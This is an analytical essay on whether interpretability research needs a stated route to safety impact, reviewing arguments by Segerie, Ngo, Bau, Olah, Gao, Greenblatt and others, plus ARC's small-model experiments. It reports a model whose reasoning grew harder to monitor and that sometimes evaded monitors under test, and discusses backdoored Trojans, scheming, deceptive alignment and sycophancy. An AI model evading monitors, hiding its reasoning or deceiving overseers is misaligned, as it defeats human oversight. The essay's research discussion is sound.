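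Three years later, this alternative looks less secure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It still wants to preserve readable reasoning, but says the results show that auditing methods that go beyond it are important. Gizmodo quotes Astra's safety documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored, and notes that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling this kind of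 monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design that runs activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about its effect on Astra than that other companies might follow Astra's example and take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

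Astra does not disprove Segerie's hypothesis. It still writes out its reasoning, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. Segerie could also point out that he had warned against such designs. But if readable text becomes less dependable, a working tool for reading internals becomes more valuable. If the chance that text is enough fell from 60 to 40 per cent (the second figure is invented), the chance that developers need something else would rise from 40 to 60 per cent, making a tool that could do the job 50 per cent more valuable. This does not make researchers any more likely to build one.

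### The field's record

Segerie took many of his criticisms of existing work from Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, who had begun *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* six months earlier. In its 12 posts, Casper asks why interpretability has not produced more tools that help with real problems if it is supposed to help align highly intelligent systems. Segerie adds that no leading product, such as ChatGPT, was publicly known to use an interpretability technique. The image generator Stable Diffusion did have a safety filter, but it only measured how similar each picture was to a list of banned concepts.

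Casper wanted researchers to work more like engineers. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a network. Since the researchers know which Trojans are there, they can tell whether a tool has found them. The benchmark tests only the tool, so a project that began in curiosity could pass where one with a detailed theory of impact fails.

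*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the mechanistic approach rests on a mistake. Segerie had recommended Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as an example to follow. The essay, published in AI Frontiers, responds in part to Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. It compares neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph short enough to keep in mind. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where safety failures often occur.

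The paragraph sets a harsher standard than most projects need. Programmers can understand a large program without holding all of it in mind, because they can study one part at a time. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, at least for anyone who wants to certify that a model is safe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values, so they could not have shown what the model had learned. In 2023 DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. When the task's format changed slightly, the components DeepMind had identified no longer performed as well.

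Others read the record more favourably. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for language models, and that other findings improved image models. These examples show that the field has produced something useful, but mostly by making AI more capable, which is not what Segerie was asking for. Another example, better methods of steering language models from the inside, is closer to safety. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* is the most sympathetic to doubts about the pace of progress. It compares the field to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers had many new ways to probe atoms but did not know which of their findings were fundamental.

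Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and they would reduce mechanistic work rather than end it. Greenblatt also saw a clearer use for such top-down methods, and Segerie was more hopeful about them in his review than in his essay. These critics therefore object mainly to attempts to explain a model from its smallest parts upwards, and much less to probes and steering vectors.

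### What a failed route means for a project

Segerie's objections would affect projects differently. If enumerative safety cannot work, a project whose only purpose is to complete the list of features is no longer justified. That would not undermine the researcher's project in the Eiffel Tower example, because her tool does not need every feature. But she still has to answer Segerie's objections to auditing by explaining why auditors could not catch the same lies by questioning the model, and why her tool would work on a model that nobody had trained to lie.

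She might also hope that her findings will help in a way nobody has listed. Suppose her project has a 10 per cent chance of helping through the listed routes and an independent 5 per cent chance of helping through something nobody has thought of. Its overall chance is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. If Segerie is right about every listed route, only the 5 per cent remains. The failure of those routes therefore weakens the case for her project, but how much depends on how many of the possible uses were listed. Ngo, who thinks people can rarely imagine the uses of a breakthrough beforehand, would put the 5 per cent figure much higher.

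Whether she should stop depends on what else she could do. Nanda's list includes the question of how understanding AI systems could possibly not help, and Segerie replied that money and researchers are limited. Suppose she could work on behavioural tests with an 8 per cent chance of an equally large benefit. His critique would then give her a reason to switch, because accepting it lowers her current project's chance from 14.5 per cent to 5. If her best alternative had a 3 per cent chance, she should carry on with the Eiffel Tower project even if he is right about the whole list.

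## The case against asking for a route in advance

Richard Ngo thought Segerie had made a more basic mistake than misjudging particular routes. In his view, people should not evaluate novel science by its expected uses, because they can't foresee what it will be used for. Even if a critic refutes every use on a list, the science may have uses that nobody has thought of yet.

### Ngo's two objections

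In his 2023 reply to Segerie, Ngo asks readers to imagine describing the useful applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical uses. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Big breakthroughs open up uses that are very hard to imagine beforehand.
2. The lack of a convincing use is therefore a poor reason to reject research that might lead to a breakthrough.
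3. Interpretability is the best available way to a principled understanding of deep learning, the method of training networks with many layers.
4. This understanding would be valuable enough to justify the work, even if nobody can yet say how people will use it.
5. Interpretability is therefore worth pursuing without a list of routes.

The fourth step is close to a theory of impact. Segerie had written that he wanted AI systems to be safe by design, and Ngo answered that the way to get safety by design is to understand what happens inside the networks. Ngo therefore has a reason to expect a benefit, but it applies to the field as a whole. He objects to tracing a path from a particular finding to a particular use.

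Rohin Shah accepted much of the first step but doubted the third. He does not reason backwards very far from his theories of impact, because it is hard to predict what tools several more years of work will make possible. But he said he would not be doing basic interpretability research if his goal were a principled understanding of deep learning. Someone with that goal might instead work on the mathematics of training, or measure how networks' abilities change with size.

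Even if every step holds, the conclusion does not show how many people should do the work. Segerie had reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme in 2023 were about interpretability. Ngo conceded that, given numbers like these, junior researchers were probably giving the field too much weight.

In December 2025 he made a stronger claim in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He was sceptical of the team's focus on theories of change, maximising impact and work that proves useful within ten years. He expected that such reasoning "itself steers people away from making important scientific contributions", which often come from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then having to do so before inventing the theory, and then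 having to consider only plans they thought would work within ten years.

In 2023 Ngo argued that people would give bad answers if asked for a theory of impact. He later argued that asking for one does damage. This would count even against the mild requirement that researchers have a few routes in mind, since he thinks the habit of mind is the problem. However, he presents the damage as something he expects, and says he doesn't know much about what went well or badly for Google DeepMind's team. Studies of research funding offer some evidence on a related question, though mostly from other sciences.

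### Galileo and the glassmakers

David Bau answers the Google DeepMind team with a history of the telescope in his essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Bau runs an interpretability lab and led the 2018 project that removed trees from generated pictures of churches. He had given the team feedback on a draft of its post and wrote the essay after speaking about the post at a mechanistic interpretability workshop.

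In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were practising what Bau calls "pragmatic glassmaking". They ground their finest glass into lenses for spectacles, which effectively doubled the wearers' working lives. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on an instrument that made distant things look near. Galileo heard about it the following year, built his own within days and soon increased the magnification from three times to twenty. He took it up a bell tower to show the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary.

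Galileo then pointed his telescope at the sky, though he had no practical reason to. He saw craters on the Moon and moons around Jupiter, which Bau describes as the first direct evidence that the Earth is one planet among others, as Copernicus had proposed about sixty years earlier.

Bau thinks AI has brought us to a similar moment. For thousands of years, humans were the only clear example of rational thought, and philosophers such as Aristotle and Descartes treated reason as what defines us. AI is a second example, and researchers can inspect every calculation it makes and every moment of its learning. They can therefore turn old philosophical questions about thinking, belief, meaning, agency and consciousness into scientific ones. Bau wants them to do this alongside the pragmatic work, even where the answers have no practical use.

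Bau divides his lab's research by motive. Adversarial work looks for gaps between a model's output and its internal representations, as a lie detector would. Empowerment work tries to keep people able to understand the world when AI does much of the thinking. He considers empowerment his lab's most important aim and wants more work on it, and he recommends the project that taught chess players new concepts from AlphaZero. The work he defends in the essay is scientific and includes research on how language models store facts, so the researcher in the Eiffel Tower example could justify her project to him without mentioning auditors.

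She might have more trouble with a funder who is paying to reduce risk. Bau values interpretability partly because it could change how people see their place in the universe, as Galileo's discovery did. That is a good reason to study how models think, whether or not it makes them safer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that theories of change probably matter less to someone whose goal is scientific understanding. But the funder needs some reason to expect that an answer to "what is belief?" will reduce risk.

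Bau's essay contains a possible argument against asking for a route in advance. He wonders whether a model with a hidden objective is necessarily lying, and suggests that a deeper study of deception would trace an intent to create a false belief. On this view, nobody can build a good lie detector before working out what belief and intent are in a network. The argument is plausible, but it is also the beginning of a theory of impact, because it connects research on belief and intent to building better lie detectors.

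### Looking before choosing a goal

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah defends curiosity without relying on distant breakthroughs. He describes the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not yet settled on basic concepts and methods. He expects such a field to learn more from people who follow their own tastes, including their sense of beauty, than from "explicit back-chaining from safety goals". Researchers need to understand the subject better before they can plan a route to those goals.

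Olah also explains how a researcher who starts from the question she cares about can fool herself. A network performs so many computations that some will correlate with almost anything she looks for. His example is a vision model that recognises dog heads and has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in an earlier layer. A probe on that earlier layer can predict very accurately whether the picture contains a dog's head, so the researcher may conclude that the layer has a dog-head detector when it only has detectors for the parts. He therefore prefers to start with small pieces of the network, without a theory of what they do, and to build up from claims he can check.

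A researcher looking for lies could make the same mistake. Her probe might respond to things that usually accompany a lie, such as an invented name, and miss a lie that lacks them. A plan made in advance can also depend on a concept that doesn't match anything in the network. In the third step of the Eiffel Tower project, a tool compares the fact a model recalls with what the model decides to say. This assumes that recalling and deciding are separate processes, and the researcher can't know whether they are until she has looked inside the network.

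But this is mainly an argument about method, and a researcher who accepts it can have a goal. She could choose to work on lie detection and still study the network from the bottom up.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford researcher Christopher Potts says he is reluctant to dismiss any research area outright because he might steer people away from something important. He has seen neural networks go from what most people considered a dead end to the basis of the whole field. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, went from deeply unfashionable to central in 2022, seemingly overnight. Potts also thinks AI urgently needs scientific theories, and he compares a researcher who denies this to a structural engineer who sees no need for models of wind shear.

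Potts admits that he has no safety success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people detected the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic finding. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts says, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

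Like Ngo's remark about safety by design, this is a reason to fund the field, but it doesn't help a funder decide which interpretability project will be useful when the tests fail.

### Examples chosen from the successes

Ngo's examples are electricity, Galileo, Newton and Darwin. Potts ends with four fields that people once dismissed as obscure: theoretical physics, which later made the atomic bomb possible; number theory, which modern encryption relies on; information theory, which digital communication depends on; and neural networks, which are now the basis of AI. These are all successes. Many other people must have followed their curiosity for years and found nothing that anyone remembers, so these examples can't show how often curiosity-driven research succeeds.

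Suppose, for example, that 10,000 researchers follow their curiosity and make ten breakthroughs, while 1,000 others work towards a stated use and make two. A history of great discoveries will then consist mostly of curious people, who made ten of the 12 breakthroughs. But they made only one breakthrough per 1,000 researchers, compared with one per 500 for the others. Ngo could reply that curiosity leads to breakthroughs large enough to make up for the lower rate. He may be right, but he would need to know about the failures as well as the successes to show it.

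Some of the examples also fit the argument less well than others. Claude Shannon founded information theory while working at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, so its use in communication was unsurprising. Galileo could not have planned a use for Jupiter's moons before he had seen them, but within a few years he was proposing them as a clock for finding longitude at sea. A rule that made him name a use beforehand would have stopped him, but one that gave him several years to find a use would not. The atomic bomb shows only that theoretical physics turned out to matter, not that it made the world safer. Curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about.

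The examples do show that people often can't foresee the details. Someone studying electricity in the eighteenth century could not have described a computer, but she had seen lightning and had good reason to think that anything so powerful would be worth understanding. Likewise, a researcher today may have reason to expect a finding to be useful without being able to say how.

Olah suggests one such reason when he compares theories of large and small things. The ideal gas law describes how a gas behaves until the gas condenses into a liquid, and then it fails completely. Predicting that failure requires a theory of the gas's smaller parts. Similarly, researchers who understood a network's parts might be able to predict when a pattern in its behaviour will stop holding. That would be useful for many patterns, including a model's good behaviour in tests, and nobody has to choose one in advance.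 Segerie objects that interpretability has not yet produced reliable predictions. But that objection is about whether the work is likely to succeed, which the two sides can debate without a detailed route.

### How much curiosity its defenders would allow

Without a reason of this sort, the argument would justify any project that somebody finds interesting, and none of these defenders of curiosity claims that. For example, a researcher could defend spending two years naming every neuron in an obsolete model on the grounds that nobody foresaw the uses of electricity.

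Ngo, who had complained of too much forward-chaining in machine learning, favours it when it leads to questions where researchers get useful feedback and learn something about how the world works. Olah has a long-term safety goal, although he admits there is a significant chance it won't work. His case for following one's tastes also depends on the field being young, and it will weaken as researchers come to agree on what they are studying. Potts would rather judge a field claim by claim than accept or dismiss all of it. He wants interpretability researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off a method, and to produce more concrete improvements to models. He also advises them to diversify away from AI safety, which would leave some of the work with no connection to the goal a safety funder cares about.

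Bau qualified his argument after he published his essay. A reader named Davi objected that Galileo's curiosity had a purpose, because he had been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, added a passage about the dispute over Copernicus, and wrote that some questions are more important than others. He had not meant to recommend "idle random musings". Another reader thought that Galileo was curious about the planets because he could now get definite answers to questions that people could previously only speculate about.

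A funder could turn these limits into a test. The Eiffel Tower researcher would have to name the general question her experiment bears on, such as whether a model stores a fact in one place or in many, explain why present methods can answer it, and say what result would show that she was wrong. She would not have to say who will build the lie detector or whether it will work on later models. This test is much easier to pass honestly because it covers the next few months of work, not the next ten years. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which questions are important, and researchers are likely to consider their own important.

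### Whether incremental work is enough

In the same 2025 comment, Ngo complained that much of AI safety had given up on solving the problem. He called a generation of researchers "marginalist", with examples including tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasting, frightening demonstrations and proposals for new laws. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction, although he later added that it was significantly more principled than the rest.

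Shah replied that some people believe they can substantially reduce the risk through incremental work. In his view, the "vast, vast majority" of progress in the world comes from such work, so anyone who thinks it can succeed here should generally prefer it.

Ngo then regretted the word "marginalist", because it had run together two things he was sceptical of, and he distinguished three kinds of work:

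- **Political work** aims mainly to influence governments and companies, and no longer tries to make the models themselves better aligned.
- **Engineering-type work** tries to make models better aligned, but without seeking a fundamental understanding of why its methods work.
- **Science-type work** could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeds, people will know in advance that the result can be relied on.

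Ngo wants more science, and he thinks ambitious interpretability was an attempt at it. Pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering, but he suspects it may turn out to be mostly political. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently when tested could help developers correct the models' faults, but it could also be used to produce evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies.

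Shah's examples of promising work included monitoring a model's chain of thought and AI control, which tries to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. He thought any of these could decide whether a catastrophe happens, though perhaps no one would know beforehand that the problem was solved. He also pointed out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense covers much of what most people call science, including much academic research. This makes the historical examples even less decisive, since many ordinary scientific successes would support Shah's side.

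Shah thought the real disagreement was about whether engineering-type work reduces the risk, and that Ngo should have said so from the start. He had assumed that Ngo expected everyone to die unless people came to understand intelligence from first principles. Ngo denied this and put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent. He held that work has to aim at something principled to be "robustly positive". Only mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to be a rational agent, seemed robustly good to him. He could not tell whether tests of models and almost all governance work help, do harm or make no difference. He thought engineering-type work might still reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that it could easily backfire.

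Shah agreed that his work could backfire, as almost anything can, including a donation to a malaria charity. But he expected such work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially. The chance of backfiring can change which project is better, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an engineering-type project has a 30 per cent chance of reducing the risk by one unit, and a science-type project has a 2 per cent chance of reducing it by ten. Their expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.2 units, so the engineering project is better. If the engineering project also has a 20 per cent chance of increasing the risk by one unit, its expected benefit falls to 0.1 and the science project is better. Two people who agree about Newton and Darwin could therefore choose different projects because they disagree about the chance of backfiring.

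Shah also found it odd to combine such doubts with a belief that catastrophe is fairly unlikely. He assumes that the chance of success in a complicated situation follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at both ends and steeply in the middle. An improvement that multiplies the odds of success by 1.22 (again an invented figure) would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 55 per cent, but a 2 per cent chance to only about 2.4 per cent. Anyone who thinks the outcome is uncertain should therefore expect many modest improvements to be worth making.

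Shah listed some exceptions. The world might be either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, with nobody knowing which, so that modest improvements would rarely change the outcome. Or people might have almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements. He considered these views unusual, but thought Ngo might hold the second. Ngo said he was probably more willing than Shah to claim that a broad group doing incremental work would not reliably improve things. Shah replied that he gave any part of the safety community at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, so he still did not see exactly where they differed.

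Asking for a route in advance does relatively little harm if Shah is right about incremental work, because researchers can describe the benefits of many of the best projects before they start. But if Ngo is right, the requirement favours projects whose benefits are easy to describe but may not be real, and it turns people away from the work he trusts most.

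## The case that one long-term goal justifies many projects

Ngo trusts ambitious interpretability because it aims at something principled, but he doesn't say how a researcher could tell whether her project is bringing that closer. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, tries to answer this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 as his personal view. He argues that a full understanding of neural networks would be valuable enough to pursue directly, and that researchers can already measure their progress towards it.

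On this view, the long-term research programme needs a theory of impact, and each project only has to advance the programme. The researcher in the Eiffel Tower example would keep the first two of her six steps, in which she finds the components that retrieve the fact and shows that they are used for other facts too. She would report how much of the model's behaviour her explanation accounts for, but would not have to say who will build the lie detector.

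### What full understanding would add

Gao expects full understanding to help when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, for instance when a well-behaved model might be scheming. He compares behavioural tests to print statements, commands that display a value while a program runs. Each one reveals a little, and together they can mislead. A programmer who switches to a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, may immediately find that many of her assumptions were wrong.

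Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future systems, which will probably look very different from today's. A developer who improves a model's behavior by trial and error can't say when the fix will stop working. Gao compares this to changing a program's settings until an error goes away. If the developer knew why the fix worked, she would have a better idea of which changes to the model might break it.

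One commenter on the essay thought that pragmatic methods can be only so useful, because models might learn to fool a tool. With a deeper understanding of models, developers could instead correct the cause of bad behaviour.

Another commenter asked what "full understanding" means. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, she would have to hold all its detail in her head. Even with plenty of time for each question, she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates her answer. If good but imperfect arguments are enough, the commenter did not see why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. He still wanted most of the work to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

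### How Gao measures progress

Gao admits that he has no watertight definition, but says the same is true of artificial general intelligence, and companies have still made rapid progress towards it by improving on imperfect measures. He proposes two kinds of measure for interpretability:

- **Feature quality.** Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanation is right, the model performs as well as before.
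- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In a strict test called causal scrubbing, they replace activations that should not matter, according to their explanation, with activations from other inputs. The model's performance should hardly change.

Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures the field can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker ones, and Gao defines progress as getting results on stronger and stronger measures. The incentive to make this kind of progress is weak, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

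His main evidence is a comparison with the 2022 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". That circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the analysis did not cover the layers between the heads. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

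They also used a slightly stricter test of whether anything outside the circuit matters, replacing everything else with its average value across all the training text. Averages over only sentences about Mary and John would still carry information about that kind of sentence, which could hide a gap in the explanation.

However, Gao's team found these circuits in new models it trained to be easier to interpret. Gao thinks the method could be extended to existing models, perhaps by linking a small part of one to an interpretable model, but he says the method itself cannot scale to the most advanced systems. He hopes instead that researchers will build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

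### How complete an explanation has to be

In his 2023 comment on Segerie's essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. Researchers would need to be able to explain 90 per cent of the optimisation that training applied to almost any randomly chosen part of a model. Roughly speaking, a model rebuilt from such explanations would perform as well as the original would have with 90 per cent of its training compute. Greenblatt thought this would probably mean explaining well over 99 per cent of the loss. His estimate of 100 million words for a trillion-weight model is for an explanation of this kind, and people would still have to fit the pieces together and use them to answer questions.

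The percentage is so high because even weak models get most of the way to a strong model's loss. Researchers commonly calculate the share of the loss explained as

share explained = (L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's own loss, Lₑ is its loss when the explanation replaces the real computation, and L₀ is the loss of a crude baseline. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7.0, a strong model 2.0 and its weaker predecessor 2.1 (invented figures). An explanation that captured only what the predecessor could do would score 4.9/5.0, or 98 per cent. It could leave out every ability that made the new model dangerous. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on how precise an interpretation should be, points out that even an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it, recovers most of the loss.

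Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated how much of a model's performance an explanation must cover to be useful in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. The dialogue included a rough estimate that an explanation covering less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would reduce that performance to the level of GPT-3.5. Nanda found this compelling but did not accept that an explanation must cover 99 per cent to be useful. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between the two models lay in a few crucial places, where researchers might focus.

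Greenblatt doubted that a partial explanation of a model would be enough, because simpler methods could compete with it. If researchers explain half of a model, the deception could be in the other half. They might still find useful clues, but a probe might find the same clues with much less work. He therefore saw no easier way for mechanistic work to compete on questions such as whether a model is deceptively aligned.

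Even a complete explanation might leave some doubt. One argument in the dialogue was that people could understand every part of a huge program and still miss how the parts interact. The sceptical speaker thought that even successful mechanistic work was unlikely to reduce the odds of deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten. If someone initially put the chance at 20 per cent (an invented figure), a tenfold reduction in the odds would lower it to about 2.4 per cent. That would not be proof, but it would be very useful to a company deciding whether to release a model.

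To show how far the field had to go in 2023, Greenblatt cited the work on curve detectors, neurons in a vision model that respond to curved lines. Researchers had explained about 50 per cent of the loss, which he thought was probably well under 10 per cent of the optimisation. Later that year, researchers supervised by Nanda explained 77 per cent of the effect of an attention head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model from repeating earlier words. A more specific explanation accounted for between 30 and 40 per cent. Gao's circuits are much simpler and pass a stricter test, but he says that neurons picked at random from his models are generally "not nearly as interpretable" as those in the circuits. The field therefore still fails the part of Greenblatt's test that guards against choosing easy examples.

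### A test with 432 weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a much smaller test of the ambitious goal in *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC thinks the field has spent too much effort on partially understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

The models ARC has studied longest take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from its weights. Anyone can also estimate the accuracy by running the model on random lists and counting the mistakes, so a good explanation should be at least as precise for the same amount of computation.

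ARC's standard for full understanding, surprise accounting, is harder to meet. Each check in the explanation that could have gone either way adds one bit of surprise, and any accuracy left unexplained adds more. The total should not exceed the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. If it does, the researchers have recorded a series of coincidences without explaining them.

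| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full, but less certain |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest model, ARC divided all possible pairs of numbers into regions and worked out what the model does in each. With a handful of calculations, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The surprise came to about 40 bits, with 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in four of the regions, and 22 for two near-equalities in the others. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model.

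The number of regions grows exponentially as the lists get longer, so this method soon becomes impractical. ARC could still reduce the work for the 32-weight model by using approximate symmetries. For the model with 432 weights, it had to look for features, and it worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do. Several of these neurons track the largest number so far while ignoring one position. This helps because, if ignoring a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest.

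ARC then used the same idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand, which reached 99 per cent accuracy and outperformed the trained model. But ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those in its own version, and still did not know how the trained model did the task. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate for the trained model that matched random testing. Some readers have since explained more of the trained model's neurons in the comments, but they have not shown that they met that standard.

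ARC has also started a contest on an easier version of the problem, in which entrants predict a network's average activations from its weights. The contest uses networks with random weights because trained ones are "remarkably hard", according to ARC's partner AIcrowd. ARC's own methods beat random testing on very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. The contest's second phase is open until 17 October 2026.

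Gao could reply that ARC's standard is harder than he needs, since a circuit can help someone find a fault without predicting the model's exact accuracy. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. Gao could also say that he trains more interpretable networks because ordinary ones are difficult to understand. But developers use ordinary networks, so he eventually has to connect the two. ARC argues that fully understanding the models in AlgZoo is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks.

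### What a project inherits from the programme

Even if the programme is worth funding, a particular project inside it may not be. The value of a project depends on how much it raises the programme's chance of success:

value of project = increase in the chance of success × value of success

Suppose full understanding would be worth 1,000 units and the programme has a 10 per cent chance of achieving it (both figures are invented). The programme is then worth 100 units, and a project that raises the chance to 10.1 per cent is worth one unit. A project that uses a familiar method to find one more circuit of the usual quality might not raise the chance at all, even though its researchers can give the same theory of impact.

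Scientific measures help tell these projects apart, but a better score doesn't always bring the goal closer. A method might raise the share of the loss explained from 50 to 70 per cent and be unable to go further. Gao faces this problem himself, because his circuits come from models that can't scale. His hope of moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 is a short theory of impact for his project, and the Eiffel Tower researcher would need something similar. She might say that if her components also retrieve people's birthplaces, others could reuse her explanation instead of starting again for each kind of fact.

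On this view, each researcher therefore has much less to explain, and whoever defends the programme has to explain the rest. Segerie had asked for a written plan for the programme. Gao's essay gives reasons, measures and milestones, but he says little about who would use full understanding or which decisions it would change. One participant in the 2023 dialogue would accept less than a full theory of change. He wanted research to have either a clear argument that it would eventually be useful or some empirical test, preferably improving performance on a useful task, and he worried about work with neither. Gao offers an argument and some tests, although his tests measure understanding rather than usefulness.

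### What would count as failure

Gao accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible", but he does not say what result would persuade him to stop. Google DeepMind's team has already moved from this goal to pragmatic work. A funder who still supports the goal of full understanding could ask for several tests in advance.

One test of progress is Greenblatt's random choice of parts. If the best circuits keep getting simpler while randomly chosen neurons remain as obscure as before, researchers are getting better at finding easy cases. Another test is how much effort it takes to understand larger models. GPT-1 has more than 100 million weights, over 200,000 times as many as the model ARC failed to understand. If models with a few hundred weights are still hard to understand after several more years of serious work, it would be hard to argue that understanding GPT-1 is within reach.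 Success on the small models would be weaker evidence that it is, because the methods may not scale.

A third test would check Gao's claim that people who understand why a safety method works can tell when it will fail. Researchers could study a small model's circuits, predict which changes to its training would break the method, and then make those changes. If they predicted no better than colleagues who had seen only the model's behaviour, the programme's explanations would lack the benefit that was supposed to justify them.

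One of Gao's readers thought an approach should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. On that timescale, one disappointing year is only weak evidence against the programme. But unless its supporters say beforehand which results they expect by the third or fifth year, they could explain away every disappointment until the ten years are over.

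## The case for exploring first and testing on a concrete task soon after

Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer to test each finding within weeks rather than wait ten years for evidence that a research programme is working. They often choose the test task only after making the discovery.

### Tools whose uses come later

In his 2023 reply to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Rohin Shah described interpretability as mainly a bet on creating "new affordances", meaning new things people can do with a model, which later alignment techniques might use. Besides his idea for AI debates, he imagined a tool that finds the consideration a model's decision depends on. For example, if a model judged some code safe only because of a reassuring comment, testers could delete the comment and see whether the model wrongly changed its answer. The tool might also help people work out whether a model involved in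 a worrying incident had deceived them, exploited a badly specified goal or just lacked a fact.

Shah didn't choose projects by working far back from these uses. He asked whether a project pushed the boundaries of what interpretability can do, and that was enough to rule out some work. He had become less keen on tracing circuits by hand for simple algorithmic tasks, because these projects kept applying the same well-tested techniques. They did still teach researchers, for instance, that a model often runs several algorithms for one task at different strengths.

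Shah also liked to try interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, even where he didn't expect it to beat other methods. A researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task. Trying the task also teaches researchers which unsolved problems stand in their way and which they can set aside. Shah had some sympathy for people who disagreed because they thought the work best suited to a practical task would do less to solve fundamental problems, such as superposition, than work aimed directly at them.

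### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its goal

Two years later, Neel Nanda's team made practical tasks central to its method. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team thanks Shah for being right about many of these points well before the team was. It now considers its former goal, near-complete reverse-engineering, far out of reach.

Some of the obstacles lie in the networks themselves. Superposition can spread a feature over several layers, so studying one layer at a time may miss it. When a researcher switches off a component, others may take over its job, leading her to underestimate what it did. SAEs still leave some reconstruction error, and models trained to be interpretable, like Gao's, need too much compute at the scale of the most advanced systems. Neither problem shows any sign of going away. The behaviour that matters has also become more complicated. Current models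 write long chains of thought, use other programs and act over many steps, and they choose each word partly at random.

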